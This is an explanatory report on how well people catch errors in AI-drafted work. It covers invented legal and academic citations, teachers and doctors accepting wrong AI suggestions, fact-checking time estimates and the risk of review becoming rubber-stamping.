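Lawyers have had ample warning since *Mata*, but courts keep finding invented citations in their filings, and some lawyers have repeated the mistake after being caught. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the opposing lawyer spotted six nonexistent cases in the defence's opening brief. The defence then filed more, bringing the total to 23 fake citations. Masnick (2026) reported that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, also put new fake cases in a corrected brief. These lawyers knew that an opponent was reading closely and that a judge might punish them, so the threat of a penalty does not guarantee a careful check.

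But these are extreme cases, and Charlotin doesn't regard invented citations as a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered", he told Robert. In 2025 he told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" than his database contained. Both statements can be true, since a large number of undetected cases could still be a small share of all filings.

Charlotin largely credits the decline during 2026 to better AI models and tools rather than to penalties. If a new model halves the number of drafts with invented cases and lawyers catch the same share as before, the number that reach court also halves, even if no one checks more carefully. Liu and colleagues doubt that penalties address the underlying causes. They note that lawyers blame a lack of time, and that many self-represented people can't afford the databases or don't know that AI invents cases.

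Penalties probably make lawyers check more, but they most encourage checking that cited cases exist. A judge can prove in minutes that a case doesn't exist, whereas a lawyer accused of misstating a real one can argue that the opinion is open to interpretation. A lawyer who mainly wants to avoid a fine can therefore look up every citation without reading the opinions. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that AI errors in filings now often take the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Selective checking would produce that pattern, but so would AI models that invent fewer cases and still misstate real ones.

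## What teachers and peer reviewers catch

A lawyer can check whether a cited case exists, but a teacher reviewing an AI-suggested essay mark often has no single right answer to check it against, because two good teachers may mark the same essay differently. Academic peer reviewers, the experts who advise conferences and journals on which papers to publish, could look up every reference in a paper, but organisers and editors don't usually ask them to.

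A few experiments show how teachers respond when AI marks work incorrectly, but almost nobody has counted the faults in AI-written lessons and test questions before and after a teacher checks them. Researchers know more about invented references in academic papers, because they can search published papers for them.

### Teachers who see a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work that deserved either 8 or 2 out of 10 but had deliberately been given a 5. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. Every teacher also saw which of the student's five answers were right, so the correct mark was easy to work out. The teachers then gave their own marks.

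When work that deserved an 8 had been given a 5, the teachers' final marks were still out by an average of about 1.4 points if they believed a colleague had marked it, and about 1.6 if they believed AI had. They corrected slightly more than half of the three-point error in the first case and slightly less than half in the second. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as subject, age and experience, the researchers found that 22 percent more error remained when the mark was labelled as AI's.

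When the work deserved a 2, the label made no significant difference, but teachers left more of the error in place, about 1.9 points with a colleague's mark and 1.8 with the AI's. Some may not have wanted to give a struggling student such a low mark.

These averages don't show how many teachers corrected the mark. An average error of 1.6 points could mean that about half the teachers kept the 5 and the rest corrected it to an 8, or that nearly everyone gave a 6 or 7. The catch rate would be about half in the first case and near zero in the second, since a 6 or 7 is still wrong.

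The experiment also had no group that marked the work without seeing a suggested mark, so it can't show how much the suggested 5 changed the marks teachers would have given alone. Two other experiments include such a group in their publicly registered plans. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* was due to run from September to November 2025. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, plan to test whether training in using AI reduces marking errors.

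The AI label had the clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though some of the differences between groups could be due to chance. A school might well choose such teachers to oversee its AI marking.

Teachers rated AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, but *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Megalokonomou as saying that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The physicians in Biro's experiment trusted their AI drafts and also missed most of the errors. A reviewer's stated opinion of AI therefore seems to be a poor guide to how well they check its work.

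*AI Knows Best?* (2025) had tutors judge decisions made during tutoring sessions, and included a comparison group that worked without AI. When tutors saw a wrong answer from the AI, they were wrong 66 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent for members of the public recruited online. Expertise helped, but people who saw no AI answer made fewer mistakes on the same questions. Adding the AI's written reasons or highlighting the relevant passages did not bring the error rate down to that group's level.

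Most essays don't come with a list of right and wrong answers, so teachers may find wrong marks harder to spot in ordinary work. The University of Cambridge describes a test in which three AI models marked 761 undergraduate psychology essays from three British universities. The models were least accurate near grade boundaries, such as the one between a First and an Upper Second. A small error there changes the student's grade, but a reviewer who reads the essay may reasonably think either grade is right.

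### Errors in AI feedback

Written feedback is sometimes easier to check than a mark, especially in subjects with definite answers. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found errors in 7 percent of 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on statistics exams. The rate was about 11 percent when the student's answer was wrong and under 3 percent when it was right, so the students who most needed help were more likely to get faulty feedback.

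Sometimes the AI marked an answer wrong because it didn't allow for the student using an intermediate value supplied in the exam. A teacher would probably have to rework the calculation to notice the mistake. These figures are error rates for the AI's drafts, and there is no matching figure for how many of those errors teachers catch.

In a trial in British classrooms, human tutors reviewed messages that LearnLM, Google's AI model for teaching, drafted for pupils. According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the tutors flagged factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts, or about 0.1 percent. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor corrected it by changing a single character.

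The tutors' count leaves out errors they didn't notice, so it doesn't show what share of errors they caught. But even if they had missed five errors for every one they flagged, fewer than 1 percent of the drafts would have been wrong. Short messages that guide a pupil through a problem may give the AI fewer chances to make a mistake than detailed exam feedback does.

An engineering teacher interviewed for *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) compared AI grading to a new teaching assistant and said, "I still review and make final grading decisions". The Greek teachers also made the final decision, but on average they left about half of the error in place.

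### The Massachusetts essays

In 2025 an automated system gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays from the MCAS, Massachusetts's state tests for schoolchildren. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the state blamed a temporary technical problem. A spokesperson said people also score 10 percent of the essays to check for discrepancies. Under the state's scoring rules, in Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, that percentage applies to grades 3 to 8, and a person must score every grade 10 essay.

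In the lower grades, people read only one in ten of the essays the AI scored, but a parent who heard that people check the AI's scores might assume that somebody had read their child's essay. Checking a 10 percent sample can directly correct only about a tenth of the wrong scores, so its main use is to alert the state to a wider problem.

The sample should have had a good chance of catching the problem. If the state chose it at random, human scorers would have read roughly 140 of the 1,400 essays. The state hasn't explained why those readings didn't reveal it. The 140 discrepancies may have been hard to notice among some 75,000 essays with two scores, since scorers often disagree by a point.

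In mid-July, when districts could still challenge the preliminary results, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some students' essay scores looked wrong. An assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, reread three of the essays and found that the scores on two were off by one or two points. The third had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

The testing contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored, and the state said it had resolved the problem by early August. Families usually receive full reports in the fall, so the correction probably came in time for most of them.

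The Lowell teacher knew the students and could see that a zero was implausible. A score of 4 instead of 5 would have been much harder to question. The public figures also aren't quite consistent. The state described the effect as one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district.

### Lessons and test questions

Teachers who use AI to write test questions seem to reject many of them. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), data science instructors report that they typically had to generate at least 15 multiple-choice questions to get five good ones. Some of the rejected questions had no correct option, one relied on a concept the AI had made up, and others were trivial.

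The instructors didn't report how many faults remained in the questions they kept. Students learned more with these questions than with no practice, which suggests that the questions were useful. The questions could still have contained errors, because a set of 20 can help students even if one is bad.

A trial published in 2024 studied lesson planning by 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools in England, according to *Teachers using ChatGPT alongside a guide to support them to use it*, an announcement by the EEF, the education charity that commissioned the trial. 129 of the teachers had access to ChatGPT and a guide to using it for classes of 11- to 13-year-olds. The others agreed not to use generative AI for those lessons.

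*ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, a trial evaluation by the research organisation NFER, reports that the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week on preparation, compared with 81.5 minutes for the other group, a saving of 25.3 minutes, or 31 percent. A panel of science teachers ranked samples of both groups' lesson resources without knowing how they had been made, and the evaluators found no evidence of a difference in quality.

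This is encouraging, and random assignment makes it stronger evidence than teachers' impressions. But a ranking doesn't measure how many errors the materials contain, so a worksheet with a wrong definition may still rank highly if its activities are good. NFER also notes that teachers typically used ChatGPT for only a single activity or aspect in a third of their lessons, so much of what the panel saw may have been human work.

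If researchers compared AI-drafted lessons with the versions used in class, as they have done with medical notes, they could count factual errors with some confidence. Teaching faults, such as an explanation that is too hard for 11-year-olds, would be harder to count because experienced teachers may disagree about whether they are faults.

### Invented references that passed peer review

AI invents academic references as well as court cases. A reference normally either exists or doesn't, so researchers can count the invented ones in papers that reviewers approved. In computer science, large conferences publish peer-reviewed papers, much as journals do in other fields.

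NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025. At least 53 of them cited work that doesn't exist, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The count comes from GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software and benefits from publicity about such cases.

Independent researchers found higher rates at three language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) ran 17,842 papers through software that flagged references it couldn't find in academic databases, then checked those references by hand. They found at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

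In 2026 the organisers of ACL themselves found more than 100 accepted papers with invented references. ACL's *Proceedings of the Conference* (2026) explains that the organisers ran an automated check on the final versions of accepted papers, had experts confirm the results, and rejected every paper that had one. ACL later decided that the authors would have to resubmit through the normal process.

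| Conference | Papers | With an invented reference | Share | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAACL 2025 | 1,929 | 35 | 1.8% | Sakai and colleagues |
| ACL 2025 | 4,510 | 86 | 1.9% | Sakai and colleagues |
| EMNLP 2025 | 4,167 | 154 | 3.7% | Sakai and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 5,290 | at least 53 | 1.0% | GPTZero |
| ACL 2026 | about 4,500 | over 100 | about 2% | conference organisers |

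The rates aren't strictly comparable. Sakai and colleagues included workshop papers, which often get a lighter review, but the problem wasn't confined to workshops, since 105 of the 154 papers at EMNLP were in its two main categories. Their counts are also minimums, because they checked only references that mentioned certain conferences or a large site for unreviewed papers.

Computing-education researchers have found the same trend on a smaller scale. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's SIGCSE TS conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. It also describes a reference from elsewhere in the field's recent literature that had a real title and the right conference but entirely wrong authors. A reviewer who searched only for the title would have found a real paper.

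These figures are error rates after review, so they don't show how many invented references the reviewers caught. ACL's organisers say that reviewers found "many" earlier in the process and that those papers were rejected, but they give no number. Authors also revise their papers after acceptance, so reviewers may never have seen some of the invented references found in 2026.

The nearest thing to a catch rate comes from biology. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 2,241 papers from bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before peer review, to their published journal versions. Of the invented references in the original papers, 85.3 percent were still there after reviewers, editors and the authors themselves had had a chance to remove them.

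The true catch rate could be higher, because the comparison includes only papers that journals published. It misses cases where a reviewer spotted an invented reference and the journal rejected the paper for good. The rate could also be lower, since authors may have cut some references for other reasons, such as shortening the paper. But a reviewer who systematically looked up references should have caught far more than 15 percent of the invented ones.

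### Why reviewers miss them

Peer reviewers mainly judge whether a paper's methods are sound and its findings new. The NeurIPS board told Fortune (2026) that it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations. But the conference's published AI policy makes authors responsible for their references and gives reviewers no specific duty to check them, so a reviewer could have followed that policy fully and still passed an invented citation.

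Checking references would also be a lot of work. The typical paper that Sakai and colleagues examined had 39 of them. At ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. At 39 references a paper, the average reviewer would have had more than 150 to look up.

Most of the affected papers seem to contain only one or two invented references among dozens of real ones. Sakai and colleagues argue that only a reader who knows the cited area well is likely to notice them, and reviewers often have to assess unfamiliar topics. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) acknowledges that rapid growth has made it more likely that less experienced people will handle papers.

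Some peer reviewers may have left the reviewing to AI. ICLR (2026) ran two AI detectors on every review and alerted senior reviewers when both classed a review as entirely AI-generated. The organisers didn't publish how many reviews were flagged, and they acknowledged that such detectors are far from perfect.

The European Commission gives peer review as an example of human review, but in an ordinary peer review, the reviewers may not even search for the cited papers. Academic authors also rarely face anyone with as strong a reason to look up each citation as a lawyer's opponent has.

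Software can do much of the searching, but people still have to check its results. ICLR's software flagged some genuine references, for instance because authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people therefore checked each flagged paper before the organisers rejected it, and authors could appeal. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) shows how wrong an automated count can be. A second audit of 50 AI survey papers sent 326 suspicious references for closer checking and found that only 13 of the 9,012 references that could be checked were invented. The first version of the audit had reported a rate roughly a hundred times higher.

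Conferences disagree about how serious an invented reference is. ACL treats one as a breach of publication ethics and grounds for rejection. The NeurIPS board said that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper, which is true, since one fake citation in the introduction doesn't undermine a sound experiment. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, raises the question of what an invented reference reveals about the quality of the rest of the paper. Such a reference at least suggests that the author didn't open that source, which is a reason to check the others.

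Invented references may become harder to catch. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of nonexistent works because other papers have cited them. A reviewer who looked up one of these titles would get a result and might stop there, though trying to open the paper would expose the fake. Zhao and colleagues believe that real sources cited for claims they don't support are more common than invented ones, but their audit didn't count these mismatches.

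## How long a real check takes

Peer reviewers and lawyers may not have time to look up every citation. A publisher can estimate whether its own reviewers have enough time with a simple sum:

review time = reading time + (number of factual claims × time to check one claim) + editing time.

Suppose an editor reviews a 600-word AI-drafted article that makes 15 factual claims. Reading it at 200 words a minute takes three minutes, checking the claims at two minutes each takes 30, and editing takes five, for a total of 38 minutes. Reviewing 200 such articles a day would take about 127 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 16 editors.

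These inputs are illustrative, but they show how much the editing time depends on what "reviewed" means. An editor who only reads the articles needs three minutes for each, or 10 hours a day for all 200. A publisher with two editors could truthfully say that a person had read everything it published, but it would need eight times as many editors to check the claims.

### How long one claim takes

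Two minutes per claim is close to what researchers have measured when reviewers already have the likely evidence. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had professional annotators check claims from AI answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. Each claim came with up to ten web pages from an earlier search. The annotators still took three minutes per claim on average, including the time to read the AI's answer and copy out the evidence. The pages didn't settle 29 percent of the claims, and for those an editor would have had to keep looking or phone someone.

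Doctors took nearly as long with hospital records. In Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues' *VeriFact* (2025), 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays, some written by AI and some by doctors. Three clinicians judged each statement, averaging 2.4 minutes per check. When at least one of them thought a claim in an AI-written summary was unsupported, the clinicians agreed only 34 percent of the time.

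Reviewers are much faster when they have a page that contains the answer. The annotators for *MUCH* (2025), a collection of short AI answers for testing error detectors, could consult such a page on Wikipedia. They judged about 350 claims an hour, although most were fragments of a few words.

| What reviewers had | Time per claim | Time for 15 claims | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Wikipedia page with the answer | 10 seconds | 2.5 minutes | *MUCH* |
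| The patient's record | 2.4 minutes | 37 minutes | Chung and colleagues |
| Up to ten web pages that might help | 3 minutes | 45 minutes | Niwa and colleagues |

The studies checked different claims, but finding the evidence probably accounts for much of the gap. In a small trial for *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), annotators who had to collect their own evidence needed more than four hours for a document of about 400 words. Some of that time went on labelling that an editor wouldn't have to do, but collecting evidence took the most time, particularly on unfamiliar topics.

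The number of claims is just as uncertain. Chung and colleagues' software split one hospital summary of about 140 words into 30 claims. At that rate, a 600-word article would contain nearly 130, and checking them all at two minutes each would take more than four hours. An editor who checks only 15 has judged the rest not important enough to check.

Niwa and colleagues paid about $2.50 for each check. At that rate, checking even 15 claims would cost $37.50 for one article and $7,500 a day for 200 articles.

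### Reviewers who already know the facts

Some newsrooms spend far less time than this. Trattner, who directs a media research centre in Norway, asked three of the country's news organisations how long their human checks take. None had measured it, so the figures are editors' estimates. Trattner discloses that two of the three, Schibsted Media and the regional daily Bergens Tidende, help fund the centre, and that he is preparing a grant application with the third, the small local paper Fjell-Ljom.

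Schibsted's VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 new articles a day. An AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each one, so reviewers have much less to check than they would with an AI-written article. A second model checks the suggestions first, and in October 2026 it rejected about one in six across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

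At Bergens Tidende, reporters write 15 to 20 stories a day, and AI writes a short version of each. The paper's development editor estimates that checking a short version takes a reporter between a few seconds and two minutes, while writing one takes three to five minutes. An editor's check adds a minute or two. About one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the AI has missed the main point.

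The check is quick because the reporter already knows what happened. The reporting may have taken hours, but the newspaper would have spent those hours anyway. If AI had drafted the story from a press release, nobody at the newspaper would know what happened, and an editor would have to find out before judging the draft.

Trattner contrasts the Norwegian estimates with two surveys of office workers, who often have to check documents about work they didn't do. In one, by the software company Workday, rework took up nearly 40 percent of the time that AI saved employees. In the other, by researchers at BetterUp and Stanford, each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't took nearly two hours to deal with. These are self-reports about longer documents, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from who does the checking.

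Knowing the story doesn't guarantee a good check, since the Sacramento Bee's reporters missed an error in an AI rewrite of their own article. Authors are also badly placed to catch their own mistakes. If a reporter misheard a figure, an AI summary that repeats it will look correct to them, but an outsider who looks it up might catch it.

Doctors who use AI scribes are in a similar position to the Norwegian reporters, because they were present at the visit. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a study of 68 orthopaedic patients, found that a physician took an average of 55 seconds to edit the AI's note, compared with 81 seconds to document the visit without AI. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. The notes and software differed, so the two editing times can't show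 how much time doctors save by remembering the visit.

Most studies find that AI saves time on notes. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pooled 17 studies that counted reviewing and editing time, and found a clear overall saving. But the results varied widely, and their pattern suggested that studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. A saving also doesn't show that the review was careful, since a doctor can save time by checking less.

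### Editing time and checking time

Researchers can estimate editing effort from the edits themselves, without watching anyone work. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, did this at Dartmouth with 146,000 pairs of patient messages and clinician replies from a hospital's patient portal. They trained AI models on 144,000 of the pairs and built three test sets of 100 to 300 messages from the other 2,000.

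For each test message, the researchers measured how closely an AI draft matched a reply that a clinician had written without it. A specially trained AI model checked each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. A sentence with no match counted as something the clinician would have to add, and unmatched content in the draft counted as something to delete. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the harmonic mean of the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers and the share of the draft that the clinician could keep. It is low if either share is low.

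Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given instructions on what clinicians' replies usually contain, scored 0.26, the highest of the commercial models. Its drafts covered 43 percent of what the clinicians wrote, but the clinicians could have kept only 20 percent of the drafts' text. A much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.25. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret these scores to mean that the best drafts would reduce editing by 25 to 26 percent. To protect patients' privacy, they tested the commercial models only on 100 partly artificial messages.

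When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24, so the low scores are partly due to clinicians answering the same message differently. A doctor might also accept a sound draft that differs from what they would have written, as the oncologists who edited GPT-4's drafts seem to have done. Doctors could then edit much less than the scores suggest.

But Seegmiller and colleagues compared texts and didn't time any doctors. According to *Time Is Effort* (2025), researchers who study the correction of machine translations distinguish between the edits a person makes, the time they take and the mental effort involved. The Dartmouth score estimates only the edits. If a draft tells a patient that their iron levels look normal, and the doctor would have written the same, the score counts no work, even though the doctor still has to open the test result to know that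 the sentence is true.

AI drafts can also give doctors more to check. Small models without special training included a medical assessment in 89 percent of their drafts, while clinicians included one in 34 percent of replies. The models asked about symptoms in 2 percent of drafts, compared with 36 percent for clinicians. A question to the patient needs little fact-checking, but the doctor may have to reread the record to check an assessment.

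Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, told Dartmouth that colleagues report saving about 25 percent of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that doctors would have to edit less than 30 percent of a draft to benefit substantially. By the study's measure, drafts from even the best models need far more editing than that.

A Dutch hospital did time its doctors. For *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), the researchers used computer logs of 919 replies by 100 clinicians, who could start from a GPT-4 draft or a blank page. These are the median times:

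| Stage | Blank page | AI draft, at least a tenth kept |
|---|---|---|
| From last opening the message to starting the reply | 34 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Writing or editing | 88 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Whole reply | 157 seconds | 153 seconds |

Doctors who used the drafts wrote for less time but read for longer, so they saved almost no time overall. The extra 19 seconds of reading is about enough to read a typical 53-word draft once, with little time left to look anything up. Some doctors may have checked facts while editing. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues also excluded the longest times as likely interruptions, which may have removed some of the most careful checks.

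An American study of 10,679 replies, summarised by Hu and colleagues, also found that access to AI drafts increased reading time without reducing reply time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings across such studies, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

Professional translators have long corrected machine drafts with the original text beside them. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) logged 24 translators correcting machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. Some of the fastest worked through more than 300 characters a minute. At 300, a 600-word article of about 3,600 characters would take 12 minutes, which doesn't include checking whether the original is true.

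The translators worked at widely varying speeds, but the faster ones improved the translations about as much as the slower ones. So a short review time doesn't prove that a particular reviewer was careless, unless it is too short for anyone to have read the text.

### What goes unchecked at high volume

Requiring a person to validate everything undercuts the reason for using AI to work faster or at a larger scale, according to the Reuters Institute's *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media*. If a publisher checks less, part of its output goes out without a substantive review. The table applies the time model's illustrative figures to 200 articles a day.

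| Arrangement | Staff hours a day | What no person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Check 15 claims in every article | 127 | Claims the editor considers minor |
| Read every article, check no claims | 10 | All 3,000 claims |
| Fully check a random 20 articles | 13 | The other 180 articles |
| Fully check 40 high-risk articles, read the rest | 33 | Claims in 160 articles |
| Check only three claims per article that a model flags | 47 | The other 12 claims in each article |

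Sampling keeps each check thorough but, as with the Massachusetts essays, it directly corrects only the errors in the sample. A publisher can use it to find out that its drafts are getting worse, but it doesn't justify a human-reviewed label on the other 180 articles.

Risk tiers put the effort where a mistake would do the most harm. Fjell-Ljom's editors describe a version of this in Vold's *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (2026), after using AI on more than a hundred stories. People have the final say wherever a task needs journalistic judgement or an error would be serious. But someone has to predict which errors would be serious. The Idaho Statesman's list item about a brewery closing would probably have counted as low risk, but the co-owner said sales fell by at least a fifth.

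An editor can also apply tiers within an article by checking only the most important claims. In Niwa and colleagues' data, only a quarter of the claims in the AI answers directly addressed the question. Checking just those would take about a quarter of the time but would miss 180 of the 250 false claims (72 percent). Many of the missed claims may have been harmless, though a wrong detail about a side effect or a deadline can matter as much as a wrong answer.

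A first check by another model costs very little. For *MUCH*, two OpenAI models judged about 34,000 claims for roughly $50, a job that would have taken people about 100 hours. At VG, a second model filters suggestions before journalists check them. This can reduce the errors that reach readers, but it doesn't shorten the human check unless journalists rely on the model and skip something. The one-in-six rejection rate doesn't show how many bad suggestions the second model let through.

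Reviewers who look only at what a model flags can't catch more errors than it does, so if it flags 80 percent of the errors, they will catch at most 80 percent. Chung and colleagues' AI checker agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 89 to 93 percent of statements from AI-written summaries, about as well as individual clinicians agreed with each other. But it can't detect omissions, and it treats everything in the patient's record as true. All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. Under the EU guidelines, automated review doesn't count as human review.

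Models can still help people find errors. When Fjell-Ljom's AI summarised the minutes of a meeting, which contained no quotations, it several times added some. The editors reduced the problem by having the model check the quotations in its own answer. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors in translations, and translators who saw suspicious passages highlighted corrected 16 to 20 percent more of these errors than those who didn't. The highlights didn't consistently make the translators faster, and most translators said they hadn't helped them find errors.

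Software can also shorten the check by finding the evidence and leaving the judgement to a person. *Scrutinizer* (2020) describes a system that helped professional fact-checkers at the International Energy Agency compare claims in a text with the agency's data. The system proposed a database search for each claim and decided which claims to check first. This saved considerable time without reducing accuracy. The approach works well for reports based on an organisation's own statistics, but it can't confirm claims that the data doesn't cover, such as what a witness told a reporter.

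## When review becomes rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving a text without examining its substance. A reviewer who has no time to check a draft can still approve it. For example, an editor might only fix two commas in an AI-drafted article before publishing it.

Readers can't tell whether a reviewer missed an error despite checking carefully or approved the draft without reading it. Some of the physicians in Biro's experiment may have thought hard about the sick child and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. They would have needed better information or a different way of checking, whereas a reviewer who approves drafts unread needs time or a reason to read them.

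Reviewers can also skip a check because they have good evidence that a tool rarely makes that kind of mistake. Few accountants re-add a spreadsheet's columns by hand. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of AI that reads images of lung tissue, the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3 percent). By the researchers' strict definition, adopting a wrong prediction did harm in only 12. A hospital with results like these has grounds for letting pathologists rely on the tool, but a publisher with no such results for its chatbot lacks those grounds. Even when reliance is justified, the label "fact-checked by our editors" is false if the editor trusted the software and didn't check the figures in the article, however accurate they are.

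Some reviewers examine the text but can't stop its publication. A junior editor might find a wrong dose and report it to a manager, who publishes the article anyway. The junior editor has done a substantive review, so the fault lies with the organisation. Such a reviewer would not satisfy the European Commission's definition of editorial control.

### An editor who approves 99 of 100 drafts

Suppose an editor approves 99 of 100 AI drafts unchanged and rejects one. A critic might call this rubber-stamping, the publisher might call it proof that the drafts are good, and the approval rate is consistent with both. If only one draft contained a serious error, the editor may have caught it, or may have approved it and rejected a sound draft for its dull headline. If ten drafts contained serious errors, the editor approved at least nine of them.

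What happened to the bad draft is more informative, though one bad draft may not be enough to identify a rubber-stamper. An editor who approves drafts unread will almost never stop a bad one, whereas one who catches 90 percent of them will miss only one in ten, so a miss is a reason for suspicion. But the physicians in Biro's experiment caught only about a third of the bad drafts. A reviewer with that catch rate would miss a single bad draft two times in three, so one miss hardly distinguishes an honest but weak reviewer from a rubber-stamper. The weak reviewer would miss ten out of ten bad drafts less than 2 percent of the time.

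A catch rate of zero is evidence of rubber-stamping but not proof, because rubber-stamping is defined by what the reviewer did. A manager can ask the editor what they compared the draft with, or check whether they had it open long enough to read it, though an open document doesn't prove that the editor was reading.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included critically evaluating AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual medical resources.

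Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent, and the group with partly wrong advice averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second.

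Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. If the group did as well on its three unaltered cases as the other group did, it got about 62 percent of the altered ones right. Most diagnoses would then have been correct despite the bad advice, but the training clearly hadn't fully protected the doctors from it.

The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it. Both studies tested diagnosis rather than the checking of a finished text, although a doctor who reviews a drafted reply has to do some of both.

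### Why reviewers accept bad drafts

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output unchecked, is the usual explanation for such results. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an older analysis by Parasuraman and Manzey, who traced it to how people divide their attention. People are most likely to skip an independent check when they have a lot else to think about. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. This is a problem for anyone relying on the label, because the claims hardest to verify are often the ones a reader most needs somebody else to check.

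A draft also gives the reviewer a starting point, from which people tend to move too little, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The Greek teachers who corrected only about half of a wrong mark may have been anchored by it. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI, participants thought of suggestions as templates they could modify later, which seemed to make them more willing to accept text they only loosely agreed with. Anchoring can also mislead careful reviewers, such as an editor who checks every sentence of a draft but never asks whether the article should have been about something else.

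Reviewers may mistake fluent prose for accurate prose. Participants in *Reactive Writers* praised the AI's sentence construction regardless of content. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers editing scientific abstracts changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written ones than in human-written ones. The polish may have misled them, or the AI abstracts may have needed less work. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that confident language worsens automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. A direct test would compare how often reviewers catch the same error in a fluent draft and a clumsy one.

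When errors are rare, reviewers seldom find any and have less reason to keep looking. The closest evidence is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, also described in *Augmentation or erosion*. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

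| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are large drops, and experience reduced them without eliminating them. More training also protected radiology residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with written cases. But every radiologist in the mammogram experiment saw the same run of correct suggestions, so we can't tell how much that run contributed. Errors were also common afterwards, with 30 percent of suggestions wrong. The claim that reviewers of AI text grow less careful as drafts improve is reasonable, but the evidence is still indirect.

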